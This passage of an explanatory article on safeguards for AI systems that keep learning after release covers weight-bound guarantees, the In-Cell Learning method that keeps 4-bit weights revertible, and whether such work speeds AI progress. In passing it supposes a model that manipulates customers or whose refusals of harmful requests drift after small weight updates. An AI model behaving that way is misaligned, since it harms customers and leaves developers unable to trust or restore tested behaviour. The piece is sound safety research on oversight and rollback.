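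The method is hard to apply to larger networks because it has to allow for the worst combination of changes to every weight at once. Its estimate of the possible damage grows looser with each layer, which narrows the safe ranges. In a very deep network, the early layers could end up almost frozen, leaving the model little room to learn.

The guarantee also depends on how well test examples represent the requirement. With *N* examples and 95% confidence, one of the paper's formulas requires a safety margin of

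√(ln 20 / 2*N*)

With 1,000 examples the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which may be acceptable for a hate-speech filter. For the rare unsafe answers in the earlier example, a developer would need a margin of 0.1 points, which takes about 1.5 million examples, though other formulas can need fewer when failures are rare. Someone must also turn the requirement into a score first, which is easy for "detects hate speech at least 80% of the time" but hard for "never manipulates a customer".

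*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for much larger models. To save memory, developers often store each weight in 4 bits, which rounds it to one of only 16 values available to its small group of weights. If the nearest available values are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 is stored as 0.30. In-cell learning keeps each weight within the range that rounds to its stored value. A weight stored as 0.30 might move to 0.34 but never to 0.36, so rounding the updated model again reproduces the released file exactly.

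The training formula enforces the limit:

new weight = stored weight + *M* × tanh(*u*)

*M* is the furthest the weight may move, and training adjusts *u*. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its gap. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model exactly.

In published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the researchers wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into the weights. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, recalled about 25% of the facts in a single run. The limit on each weight held almost perfectly. In one long sequence of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its gap, but none did when the researchers periodically saved the model as a new 4-bit file. A company could therefore let a model learn and still be able to restore the exact version it had tested.

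However, *In-Cell Learning* doesn't guarantee that the updated model is safe or even works, and it says that tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one. After one failed training run, the researchers forced every weight back into its gap. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, where a working model scores in the tens. If changes this small can ruin a model's ability to use language, they might also change how readily it refuses harmful requests.

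The model also runs out of room to learn. In one run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of each new task that the model learned fell from 76% to 38% over six tasks. Saving a new 4-bit file makes more room, but that file is a new release, so the developer has to test it again. For now, the strict guarantee about behaviour exists only for small networks. The method that works on large language models guarantees only that the developer can get the old model back.

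### Whether this work would speed up weight learning

Some of these safeguards could speed the arrival of the systems they are meant to make safe. Catastrophic forgetting is one of the main obstacles to weight learning, so any method that keeps safety training from being overwritten may also help a model keep its other skills. A benchmark that measures how safely agents learn can help developers build agents that learn more. Companies might also release such agents earlier if they had a gate they trusted.

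Subramani and colleagues raise the objection that their own proposals could speed up AI progress. They compare the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models safe and steerable enough for the public to use, but probably also sped up progress towards dangerous capabilities. They find it hard to say whether such trade-offs were worthwhile. They think researchers who try to promote a safer kind of continual learning should be able to explain why their project won't speed up progress overall, or why the benefit is worth the acceleration. They are fairly confident that people should be able to read what an agent has learned and undo it.

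The objection applies least to logs, rollback and comparisons with the original release, which do little to help a model learn. It applies fully to in-cell learning, which is itself a way of teaching a released model new facts. Simulated deployments are in between, because a realistic imitation of an insurer built to test agents is also a good place to train them. A researcher worried about acceleration could start with the logs and comparisons, which developers need anyway for the updates they already release.
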